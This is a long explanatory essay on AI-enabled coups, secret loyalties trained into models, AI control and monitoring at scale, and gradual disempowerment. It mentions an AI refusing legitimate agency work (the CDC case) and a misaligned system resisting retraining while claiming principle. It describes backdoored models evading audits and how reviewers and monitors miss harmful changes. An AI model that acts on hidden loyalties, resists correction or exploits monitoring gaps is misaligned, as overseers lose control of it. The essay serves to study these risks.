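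Forethought's next concern is secret loyalty, where someone deliberately trains a model to have a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. In its main scenario, a chief executive replaces his researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors, and the company eventually sells some of them to the army. Even if every official in the chain of command were honest, the army's AI weapons would still serve someone outside it.

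Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only on a particular cue, which is some evidence that planting a secret loyalty is technically possible. But in 2025 Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover. It thought that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because too many people would be involved in the work. The scenario therefore depends on AI taking over most AI research, leaving few people who could notice. The loyalty would also have to survive through several generations of models, and nobody has shown that it could.

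The remaining development is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. If everyone had equally good AI, rival groups could keep one another in check. Forethought expects access to narrow both between projects and within them. Rising costs, faster progress by whoever automates research first, and government centralization could leave only one or a few leading projects. Within each project, automation and security rules could leave only a few people with full access. A leader with that access might direct an enormous AI workforce. Forethought calculates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies, which would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people because they would not need to rest.

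The evidence for this premise is mixed. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and only three companies had led one demanding science test by April 2025. But Epoch AI found that open-weight models are only a few months behind, which suggests that a large lead is hard to keep. Such comparisons can't include a model that a company is hiding, though, and a lead of a few months would matter more if AI research sped up as much as Forethought expects.

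Forethought describes several routes to a coup, and not all of them need every one of these developments. For example, a head of state with exclusive access to superhuman political advice might dismantle the checks on his power without robot soldiers. Rejecting one premise therefore doesn't refute the whole argument. But each route requires several uncertain steps. If a route had four independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success (a number invented for illustration), it would succeed about 0.8% of the time. The real steps probably aren't independent, because the same ambitious leader would be working on all of them, so the true figure could be well above that.

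### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested part of the argument in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained small open models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician in a narrow set of situations, and to behave like ordinary assistants otherwise. In new conversations that matched those situations, the main models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. The researchers then audited the models only by questioning them and reading their answers.

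Auditors using fixed sets of test questions found nothing until they knew whom the model served. Even then, the best combination of method and model revealed the model's loyalty in only 17% of attempts. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also could not reliably tell the altered models from normal ones without knowing whom they served.

An auditor who suspects a loyalty without knowing its beneficiary could test every possibility, but the number of conversations required grows quickly. With 100 possible beneficiaries and 50 possible situations, there are 5,000 combinations. At 20 conversations each, the number Lamerton and Roger used in their automated audits, the auditor would need 100,000 conversations. The auditor would also need to compare the results with those from an unaltered model, since ordinary models sometimes gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts.

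Inspecting the training data was more promising. Another AI model read a sample of 100 training conversations and rated how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted ones. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was. These samples are very small, but one confirmed example would be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks might escape this check too.

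The results support Forethought's claim that auditors need more than a chance to talk to the model. They do not show that secret loyalties are undetectable in general. The audits were small, the models were far smaller than frontier models, and the auditors could not examine the models' internal workings, where other researchers have had some success in finding hidden behaviour. A harder problem for real audits is that the executive under suspicion may control the training data, so auditors need a right of access that the executive can't withdraw.

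### Obedience and refusal

According to Forethought, people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. A soldier can refuse to fire, and an official can leak the order or resign. If AI systems do these jobs and obey reliably, that check disappears. Forethought therefore recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, tamper with a developer's security or build a secret loyalty into an AI system.

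An AI system that is allowed to refuse orders is harder to control. Overseers need to be able to stop, correct and retrain it, and a misaligned system could resist any of these and claim to be acting on principle. Even a well-meaning system may not know enough to judge an order. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a similar delay during an epidemic could lead to deaths.

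Refusals also shift power to whoever decides what the model will refuse, which in practice is the developer. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. The appeals court majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for the court that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment. Someone could agree with both of Anthropic's restrictions and still be uneasy about a private company holding this power over an elected government.

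Orders whose legality is disputed are the hardest to handle. Forethought considers training AI systems to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, but this would give those writers too much power, since they might have intentions that no other reader could detect. A committee could interpret the rules, but if AI systems always deferred to it, the committee itself could stage a coup. If the systems interpreted the text themselves, they might act on a loophole nobody had foreseen. Forethought has no complete solution and recommends testing the rules and the models on as many strange and controversial cases as possible.

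Developers can partly resolve the conflict by separating declining an order from resisting control. A system can openly refuse to do any work on a task and still let people switch it off or retrain it, so a corrupt leader loses its help while overseers keep control of it. Forethought's proposal for autonomous weapons would train them to refuse illegal orders and also give people a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

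A leader who can order the retraining himself could still use it to remove the refusals. Forethought also suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. These alerts would replace some of the whistleblowing that automation removes, but the developer would have to set up an approved channel for them, because monitors should normally stop an agent that contacts outsiders on its own initiative.

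The case for having a model refuse orders seems strongest for a short list of extreme acts, where obeying a wrongful order would be far worse than refusing a proper one. It is much weaker for everyday disagreements about policy, where it is not obvious that a model's judgement should override an accountable official's. A short list is also easier to publish and test, but it will not stop a leader who gains power through many small steps that each look legal.

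### Two approvers and one boss

The usual protection against a dishonest person is to require the agreement of a second. Suppose 1% of the people who approve changes to a model would collude in a harmful one. A single approver then fails in one case in 100. Two independent approvers both fail with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01%, which is one case in 10,000. The SL5 standard already requires two people for sensitive operations on the weights. Forethought suggests that developers could also require several people's permission to use models without guardrails, and more approvals for projects that need large amounts of computing power.

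The multiplication is valid only if one approver's willingness to collude says nothing about the other's. Two people chosen by the same superior do not meet this condition. He may have picked both for their personal loyalty, he influences their pay and promotion, and he can tell both of them the same false story. Let *s* be the probability that he has deliberately appointed approvers who will do as he wishes. If approvers in all other cases are independent, both fail with probability

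*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01²

With *s* at 0.5%, the chance that both approvers collude is about 0.51%, or 51 times the figure for independent approvers. Adding a third approver appointed in the same way would reduce it only to 0.50%. Adding one with a different boss and an independent 1% chance of colluding would reduce it to about 0.005%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer gains more from one approver with a different boss than from several with the same one.

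Choosing approvers at random also helps. If ten out of 1,000 approvers would collude, the chance that a random pair are both colluders is about 0.009%. Someone who knows the ten and can choose the approvers will succeed every time. Approvers need protection from dismissal too. If an executive can replace anyone who refuses, and tries 20 people in turn, the chance that at least one will collude is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

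The rule delays work by adding approvals. Forethought notes that technical staff frequently retrain models in their research, and that any such retraining could produce a model that breaks the developer's rules. Requiring two signatures each time would be very burdensome, so a developer would probably reserve the strictest version of the rule for the most capable models and the largest training runs.

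### Logs, outside audits and published rules

Approval rules can't cover every command, so developers also need a way to find misuse afterwards. A log of only the model's actions can miss misuse, because the model may have done exactly what the operator requested. The log should also show who gave each instruction, and reviewers should compare the instruction with that person's role and duties, as Forethought recommends. In the billing example, a reviewer who saw that the same manager had requested and approved payments to a new account would have good reason to ask about them.

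People whose commands are logged must not be able to edit the log or choose who reads it. A log of executives' commands will contain trade secrets and may create legal risks, so a company will want to limit who can read it. The company could give access to the board's own investigators and an outside auditor, as long as the chief executive can't replace both.

Forethought recommends giving auditors access to the model's internal workings, the training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. If a company refuses to give outsiders that much access, its own staff could do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one. This compromise is much weaker when the internal auditors report to the suspect.

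A simpler measure is to compute a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and store it in several safe places. Anyone with access to the weights can later recompute the fingerprint, and a mismatch shows that somebody has altered them. The check would not reveal a loyalty planted during training, or a change to the system prompt like the one at xAI.

When a developer publishes its model spec, the document that describes how a model is intended to behave, everyone else can compare the model's behaviour with it. Forethought wants users to be able to read the spec of any model they deal with. For high-stakes uses such as AI research and the military, it would accept a redacted public version if several independent parties could see the full one. It also wants developers to report how well their models follow the spec, because a good spec is little evidence of how a model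 actually behaves.

Contracts can also contain rules of use. In 2025 Forethought found these promising because a government cannot change the terms alone. That protection proved limited in 2026, when the defence department could not rewrite Anthropic's terms but could threaten to blacklist the company and turn to other suppliers. According to Hegseth, those suppliers had never raised such concerns. If only one developer insists on a restriction, it can lose its contract without preventing the use. Legislation, or a common position among developers, would be harder for a government department to avoid.

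Forethought accepts that a leader determined to seize power could first remove many of these safeguards. But it argues that removing some would require other people's consent, and that the leader would find it harder to justify scrapping a safeguard that barely slowed anyone's work. It also thinks many potential offenders would act only if they had an easy chance. This is plausible, since locks deter casual thieves, but nobody has tested it on the leaders of AI companies.

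Safeguards against misuse by leaders can also increase the risk of misuse by customers. Forethought wants to share powerful capabilities widely so that leaders don't have exclusive access, but some customers will misuse them, as the group that used Claude for espionage did. Forethought therefore recommends different levels of access for different capabilities. It would usually make AI strategic advice available to the public, give hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems, and keep military capabilities restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them.

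## Human review that cannot keep pace with AI use

A control protocol that works for one agent can fail for a thousand, even if every deployment follows it. The engineer in the billing example may still approve each change before it goes live, as the protocol requires. But if her company adds agents faster than it adds reviewers, she eventually has more changes to approve than she can read.

A company running 1,000 coding agents that each submit 20 changes a day would have 20,000 changes to review daily. If a careful review takes five minutes, the company would need 209 reviewers working eight hours a day without a break. Ten reviewers working the same hours would have 14.4 seconds for each change. The approval log would look much the same in both cases, because it records who approved a change but not whether the reviewer understood it.

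### A company that doubled its output

A company short of reviewers can let some changes through without human review and approve others at a glance. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports both at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting.

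The researchers studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by then it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Since early 2025, the total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
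|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares changed over the same period as the volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. AI-authored pull requests were no less likely than others to get a human review, once the researchers adjusted for author, month and size. This suggests that reviewers were short of time in general, not that they had decided to trust AI's work more than people's.

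The company accepted almost the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code than a new feature. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

These figures are much weaker evidence that the remaining review would stop a harmful change. The acceptance rate is not very informative once the review itself has become more lenient. Engineers undo a change only when somebody notices a problem, so undiscovered security flaws don't affect the figures. The researchers also had no data on outages or how hard the code would be to maintain.

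This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, and the evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share held steady. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave weight to individual contributors. Review declined most clearly for "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation. The share of their pull requests that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30%, or to 40% when only projects active throughout are included.

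*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI in its open-source sample closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents attracted more comments than human ones, which suggests that reviewers were paying attention. Agents' pull requests were also accepted faster, perhaps because they were narrower in scope. Comment counts are hard to interpret if they include comments by software, which made up about half of all comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

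### Approving actions without reading them

Some agents also ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

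The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real engineer would. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated check in its own product. But low stakes can't easily explain why the testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". A reviewer with 2,000 changes a day would reach 50 in the first 15 minutes.

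People also choose to see fewer approval requests as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users.

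Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight. It says they have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, and that the ability to intervene when necessary is what matters. This is plausible for one person watching one agent, but less reassuring for somebody responsible for 100 agents, who can't watch them all. Users' interruptions are also weak evidence that they would notice sabotage, because the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections.

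Users seem to think harder about larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. Many of these rejections presumably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern. Still, a company with little review time would probably get more from reviewing one plan carefully than from hurriedly approving dozens of actions.

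### Small risks across many deployments

Even if reviewers had enough time, a risk that is acceptable in one deployment may not be acceptable in a million. Suppose each deployment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious failure in a year, and failures are independent of one another. With *n* deployments, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

If each deployment independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is 9.5% for 10,000 deployments and over 99.99% for a million. With a million deployments, about ten failures would be expected every year, even though each company could truthfully say that its own deployment was very unlikely to fail.

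The chance of at least one failure grows with time as well as with the number of deployments. If the failure rate stayed constant, 10,000 deployments would have a 63% chance of at least one failure over ten years. Stix and colleagues make a related argument without assigning probabilities. They expect AI systems to gain enough access and ability to cause a catastrophe, and they think some systems would occasionally malfunction even if researchers had solved alignment. People would then have to keep preventing a catastrophe indefinitely.

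Most failures would be far smaller than a catastrophe, and ten a year might be tolerable if each one damaged a single company. In a correlated failure, many systems fail together because they share a cause, such as the same underlying model. Suppose that deployments never fail separately, but that there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a shared flaw that makes all of them fail at once. For 10,000 deployments, the two cases compare as follows:

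| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures in a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.5% | 0.001% |
| Chance of two or more failures | 0.47% | 0.001% |
| Failures in the worst case with a realistic chance of happening | A handful | All 10,000 |

AI failures that happen all at once are more dangerous than the same expected number spread over time. A security team can deal with one failure, learn from it and protect the other deployments before the next. If deployments at 10,000 companies fail on the same morning, the companies compete for the same experts, and any that planned to fall back on another company's AI may find that it has the same flaw.

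Sharing a model lets its developer fix a flaw for everyone at once, if someone finds it in time. Splitting deployments evenly between two unrelated models would halve the worst case but double the chance that some shared flaw causes failures. That tradeoff is usually worthwhile when the worst case is catastrophic, although two sets of software cost more to maintain and test.

A good record provides little reassurance about rare failures. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A developer would therefore need about 300,000 deployment-years without a failure to support a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 per deployment-year. If all the deployments use one model, even that record is weak evidence against a shared flaw that the right conditions have not yet triggered, because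 the deployments have in effect repeated the same test.

Use of coding agents already appears somewhat concentrated in one product. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 136.1 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to coding agents, 77% of them to Claude Code. The count uses different units for different agents and leaves out private code, so the true share could be quite different. Users of one product may also run different versions of the model with different safeguards, but a flaw common to those versions could affect much of the software that agents write.

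### Thirty thousand agents at one company

The invented company with 1,000 agents is small by the standards of an AI developer. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic published the figure in September with its R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs.

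The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. Anthropic had not reached AL5 in any area it measured.

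No group of people could directly check the more than one billion decisions that the agents made in August. At 14.4 seconds each, reading them would take about four million hours, or a month's work for 25,000 people. Anthropic uses automated monitors instead. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that one monitor checks every action before it happens and blocked about one decision in 47,000. That works out to more than 20,000 blocked decisions in the month.

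Another monitor reads the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. If people had to read every flagged transcript at five minutes each, Anthropic would need 209 full-time reviewers, the same number as in the invented example. People can easily review 50 a week, but the arrangement depends on the automated review, which settles about 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts without a person. The published figures don't show how many of those are serious.

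Other companies use far fewer agents, but their use is growing. In a late-2025 survey of over 500 technical leaders, 57% said their organizations used agents for work beyond single-step automation, according to Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. Anthropic sells such agents, so it has an interest in making them look popular. Its study of Claude Code users' expertise also reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025.

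Public data on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could check figures like the 50 cases a week and read some of the transcripts that no person had read.

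### Can AI reviewers do the work?

AI could make up for the shortage of reviewers, since an AI reviewer can read all 20,000 changes and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%, and it did equally well in short and long sessions. Given this result, anyone who insists on human approval for every action has to explain why the less effective reviewer should decide.

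Results from real work are similar. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approvals contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model classified the actions. Users chose which method they used, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they were doing.

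The main doubt about AI reviewers is that they may share the blind spots of the system they review. A model that misses a certain flaw when writing code may also miss it when reviewing code, and adding a second copy would help little. If a shared blind spot covers 5% of harmful changes, no number of reviewers based on that model will catch more than 95%. If the model is misaligned, its copies might also share its aims.

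Anthropic's experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers, not the agent, chose the dangerous commands. But its results show how two reviewers can miss the same things. The automated check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused six of these, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, so the commands that the AI missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Using both reviewers would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

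Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, according to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder. The company's existing checks had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them would be an improvement, though about two-thirds would still have got through.

AI reviewers can also increase people's remaining work. Business customers who adopted Anthropic's automated check produced about 25% more pull requests than others. Some of them may already have been more productive, but if the check caused part of the difference, it saved people from approving small actions while giving them more finished changes to review.

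So a company has good reason to have AI review everything, as long as it also finds out what the AI misses. It can choose an AI reviewer from a different developer than the AI that did the work, because the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. It can also test the AI reviewer with planted faults, as it would test human reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

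### Sampling and sorting by risk

Randomly sampling changes for human review is more likely to catch a repeated fault than a single act of sabotage. Ten reviewers who spend five minutes on each change can read 960 in an eight-hour day, or 4.8% of 20,000 daily changes. If they choose at random, a single harmful change has a 95.2% chance of going unread. They have about a 91% chance of catching a fault that appears in 50 changes, assuming they recognize it when they see it.

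It also gives only a rough estimate of how common harm is. If the reviewers find nothing wrong in 960 changes, the rule of thumb gives an upper limit of about 0.3%, which would still allow around 60 harmful changes a day. After 20 working days without a finding, the limit falls to about three a day. That might be good enough for the billing program, but not for changes that could each cause a catastrophe.

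The company can spend its review time better if it sorts changes by risk. Stix and colleagues suggest first deciding whether a deployment is high-stakes, such as one in critical national infrastructure, the military or AI research. They also recommend checking whether a failure could spread to connected systems. An agent that only updates a price list belongs in a higher risk tier if another agent makes large purchases based on that list.

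Reviewers could also sort changes by whether they can be undone. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 agent actions by its business customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 160 of the company's 20,000 daily changes would be irreversible, and ten reviewers could spend half an hour on each. But 0.8% of Anthropic's sample is about 8,000 actions, and Claude made the classification, often without seeing the customer's wider system. A change that is easy to undo can also have permanent effects. For example, an engineer can close a security hole in a minute but can't recover data that somebody has already stolen through it.

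The person or system that sorts changes by risk has a lot of influence over safety, because a harmful change placed in the low-risk tier may never reach a human reviewer. The agent that wrote a change shouldn't decide its tier. Reviewers should also reserve time to check a random sample of the low-risk tier, since they otherwise have no way to discover sorting errors.

### Reporting incidents across companies

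One company may have too few deployments to notice a shared flaw. Suppose a flaw causes a visible near miss in one deployment in 1,000 each year. A company with 100 deployments has about a 90% chance of seeing no near misses in a year, and if one occurs, the company may dismiss it as an oddity. Two hundred such companies would together see about 20 a year. If they all reported to the same place, somebody could notice that the cases involved the same model and warn everyone before a worse failure.

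*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale of six warning levels. Isolated incidents in real use are Level 2. Several incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments are Level 3, and widespread incidents are Level 4. A company that knows only about its own incident can't tell which of these levels applies.

Stix and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control. But a near miss may not count as one, and the business using the agent may be the only one to see it. Businesses also have reasons to keep quiet, including fear of lawsuits and embarrassment. A reporting scheme would probably need to cover the users of agents as well as their developers, accept near misses, and protect those who report honestly. It would also need enough staff to keep pace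 with the reports.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes accompanying such reports with regular measurements, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the work they are given. These measurements would show a drop in the time people spend on review before it led to an incident.

### Limiting deployment to what people can review

A company could also refuse to run more agents than it can oversee. Let *R* be the number of reviewers, *T* the minutes each has in a day, *c* the number of changes per agent, *m* the minutes a careful review takes, and *f* the share of changes that need a human review. The largest number of agents is then

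N = (R × T) / (c × m × f)

Ten reviewers with 480 minutes each can complete 960 five-minute reviews. If each agent makes 20 changes and a person reviews every change, that is enough for 48 agents. If only 10% of changes need human review, the limit rises to 480 agents. To run all 1,000 agents, the company would have to exempt more than 95% of changes from human review.

Under a cap of this kind, a manager who wants more agents has to hire reviewers or argue openly that more changes can go without human review. Without it, a company can keep adding agents while reviewers have less time for each change, and nobody ever decides to stop reviewing properly. He and his colleagues recommend a milder approach, in which companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

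Critics can fairly object that a cap of 48 agents would lose most of the benefit of having them, and that a company adopting a cap alone might lose business to competitors without one. The human review time it protects may also do little good, since testers in Anthropic's experiment refused so few dangerous commands. A manager under pressure could meet the cap on paper by declaring more changes low-risk or assuming that a careful review takes one minute.

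These objections are strong for ordinary software, where an AI reviewer with some human sampling may do better than a tired person reading everything. They are weaker for the few deployments where one bad change could cause a catastrophe, because those produce a small part of the total work and a company can slow them down without delaying the rest. For these deployments, the cap should depend on how many planted faults reviewers catch at a given workload. If the catch rate drops when each reviewer goes from 50 changes a day to 100, the cap should be below 100, even if the formula allows more.

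## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

Hiring reviewers and capping the number of agents can let human review keep up with AI use for a few years. Over a longer period, an institution might hand so much of its work to AI that few of its staff know enough to review it, and the public might lose its influence over what the institution does. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. A monitor would have no violation to detect, because managers would have approved each transfer of work, often for good reasons.

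Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI takes over the roles that gave people that influence. It doesn't require anyone to seek power, unlike the coups that Forethought describes.

### Why institutions have served people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, complain or take their business elsewhere. They also have influence because institutions need them. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, whoever wins the election. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence explains much of why institutions serve people, and that AI could weaken it in three areas at once.

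| | What it has needed from people | What AI could supply | How the change could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and business decisions | Cheaper labour and management | Companies spend their gains on influencing governments and public opinion |
| State | Taxes, officials, soldiers and a degree of consent | Revenue from automated companies, automated administration and policing | Governments have less reason to protect people's jobs or listen to their objections |
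| Culture | People to create ideas, pay attention to them and pass them on | Most of what people read and watch, and an audience of other AI systems | Handing decisions to AI comes to seem normal |

Suppose companies replace most of their staff with AI. Workers lose wages and bargaining power, while the owners have more money for lobbying and advertising. The government now collects more tax from companies than from workers, so it relaxes the rules that slowed automation. Voters who get most of their news and entertainment from AI systems may not mind, and companies then automate further.

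Competition makes this loss of influence hard to stop, even for people who see it coming. A company that keeps people in charge may have higher costs than its rivals, and a country that does so may fear falling behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible. They would count that as an existential catastrophe even if everybody stayed alive. In this literature, the term means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

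### An agency that cannot decide without its AI

Suppose a public agency has 200 caseworkers, who each decide 500 disability benefit claims a year. The agency buys an AI system that reads every file and drafts a decision with reasons. At first the caseworkers reach their own decisions and compare them with the drafts. The drafts are usually right, so the agency asks staff only to check them, and later to check only the cases the system marks as difficult. Claimants get an answer in days instead of months.

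The agency also stops teaching new staff to assess claims unaided. If 15% of the experienced caseworkers leave each year, the number remaining after *t* years is

200 × 0.85ᵗ

After ten years, about 39 people could decide 19,500 of the 100,000 claims that arrive each year. A minister who distrusts the system can legally switch it off, but about 80,000 people would then wait for a decision. Appeals offer little protection if the official who hears them relies on the system's summary of the file.

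Suppose the finance ministry demands savings, and the agency instructs the system to interpret the rules on medical evidence a little more strictly each year. Every decision is still legal. Ten years earlier, caseworkers would have seen the effect on claimants, and some might have gone to their union or a newspaper. Now nobody on the staff handles enough cases to notice. The agency still has a human director and an appeals office, and it still reports to the legislature every year, but neither the director, the appeals staff nor the legislators can tell whether its decisions are fair.

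### Which steps have evidence

The best-supported step is the loss of skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies suggesting that sustained use of AI has similar effects, including weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. Experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own speciality, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

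Interviews with recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) show how this can happen in an office. Some recruiters became reluctant to do tasks that used to be a normal part of their job, and some junior ones were afraid to do parts of it without AI or felt unable to. Two knew they were missing a chance to learn when they used ChatGPT to research a candidate's field and write interview questions. Interviews can't show how common this is, and recruiters are not public officials. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) says a similar decline could happen over time among government caseworkers if designers are careless, but does not present it as a measured effect.

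Figures on delegation in public bodies are scarce. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines the Canadian government's public register of its AI systems and finds that about 86.3% of them are meant for government employees rather than the public. Across the register, trained staff keep the authority to decide, which is some evidence that Canada has not yet handed its decisions to AI. But a register describes how departments intend to use their systems, so the invented agency's entry would stay the same for years after its caseworkers had stopped reading the files. Few of the entries had a completed impact assessment, although Canadian rules formally require assessments for automated decision-making. Data on how often officials overrule the system, and whether they can still do the work without it, would help more.

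The later steps are predictions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, delegate more, lose the ability to decide for themselves, and finally can't contest what AI decides. The research on skills supports the claim that delegating erodes ability. It doesn't show that governments would stop serving people they no longer needed, or that changes in the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another strongly enough to overcome resistance.

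*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in people's everyday use of chatbots, suggests that teams of people and AI may compete with people working alone before AI agents compete with people directly. If these teams outcompete people working alone, but their work reflects their human members' values less faithfully, more and more important work could drift away from human values while people were still doing part of it. This too is a conjecture about how individual effects might add up. *Who's in Charge?* treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive than anything that happens in a single conversation.

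### Small harms that add up to a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe, which it calls "accumulative". In this picture, smaller harms such as manipulation, security failures, lost jobs and declining trust interact over the years and make society more fragile, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with the usual "decisive" picture, in which a very powerful AI system causes one abrupt disaster.

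Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in breakdown, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, institutions could keep running efficiently without serving people. Either could happen to the invented agency. It might decide claims unfairly for decades, or a cyberattack might disable its system during a recession, when claims had doubled and only 39 people could do the work. One failed agency would not bring down a society, but Kasirzadeh is concerned that many institutions could be this fragile at once and that their failures would spread.

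Researchers often separate existential risks from social ones such as discrimination and misinformation, and assign the two to different experts. If social harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, as she hypothesizes, an assessor who dismisses each one as too small to matter could miss the danger.

### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026), a sociological critique, disputes both accounts. It argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers, and that both describe feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, disagree about what it means, and organize.

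Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that workers displaced by AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry may organize too, and the two groups could come into open conflict.

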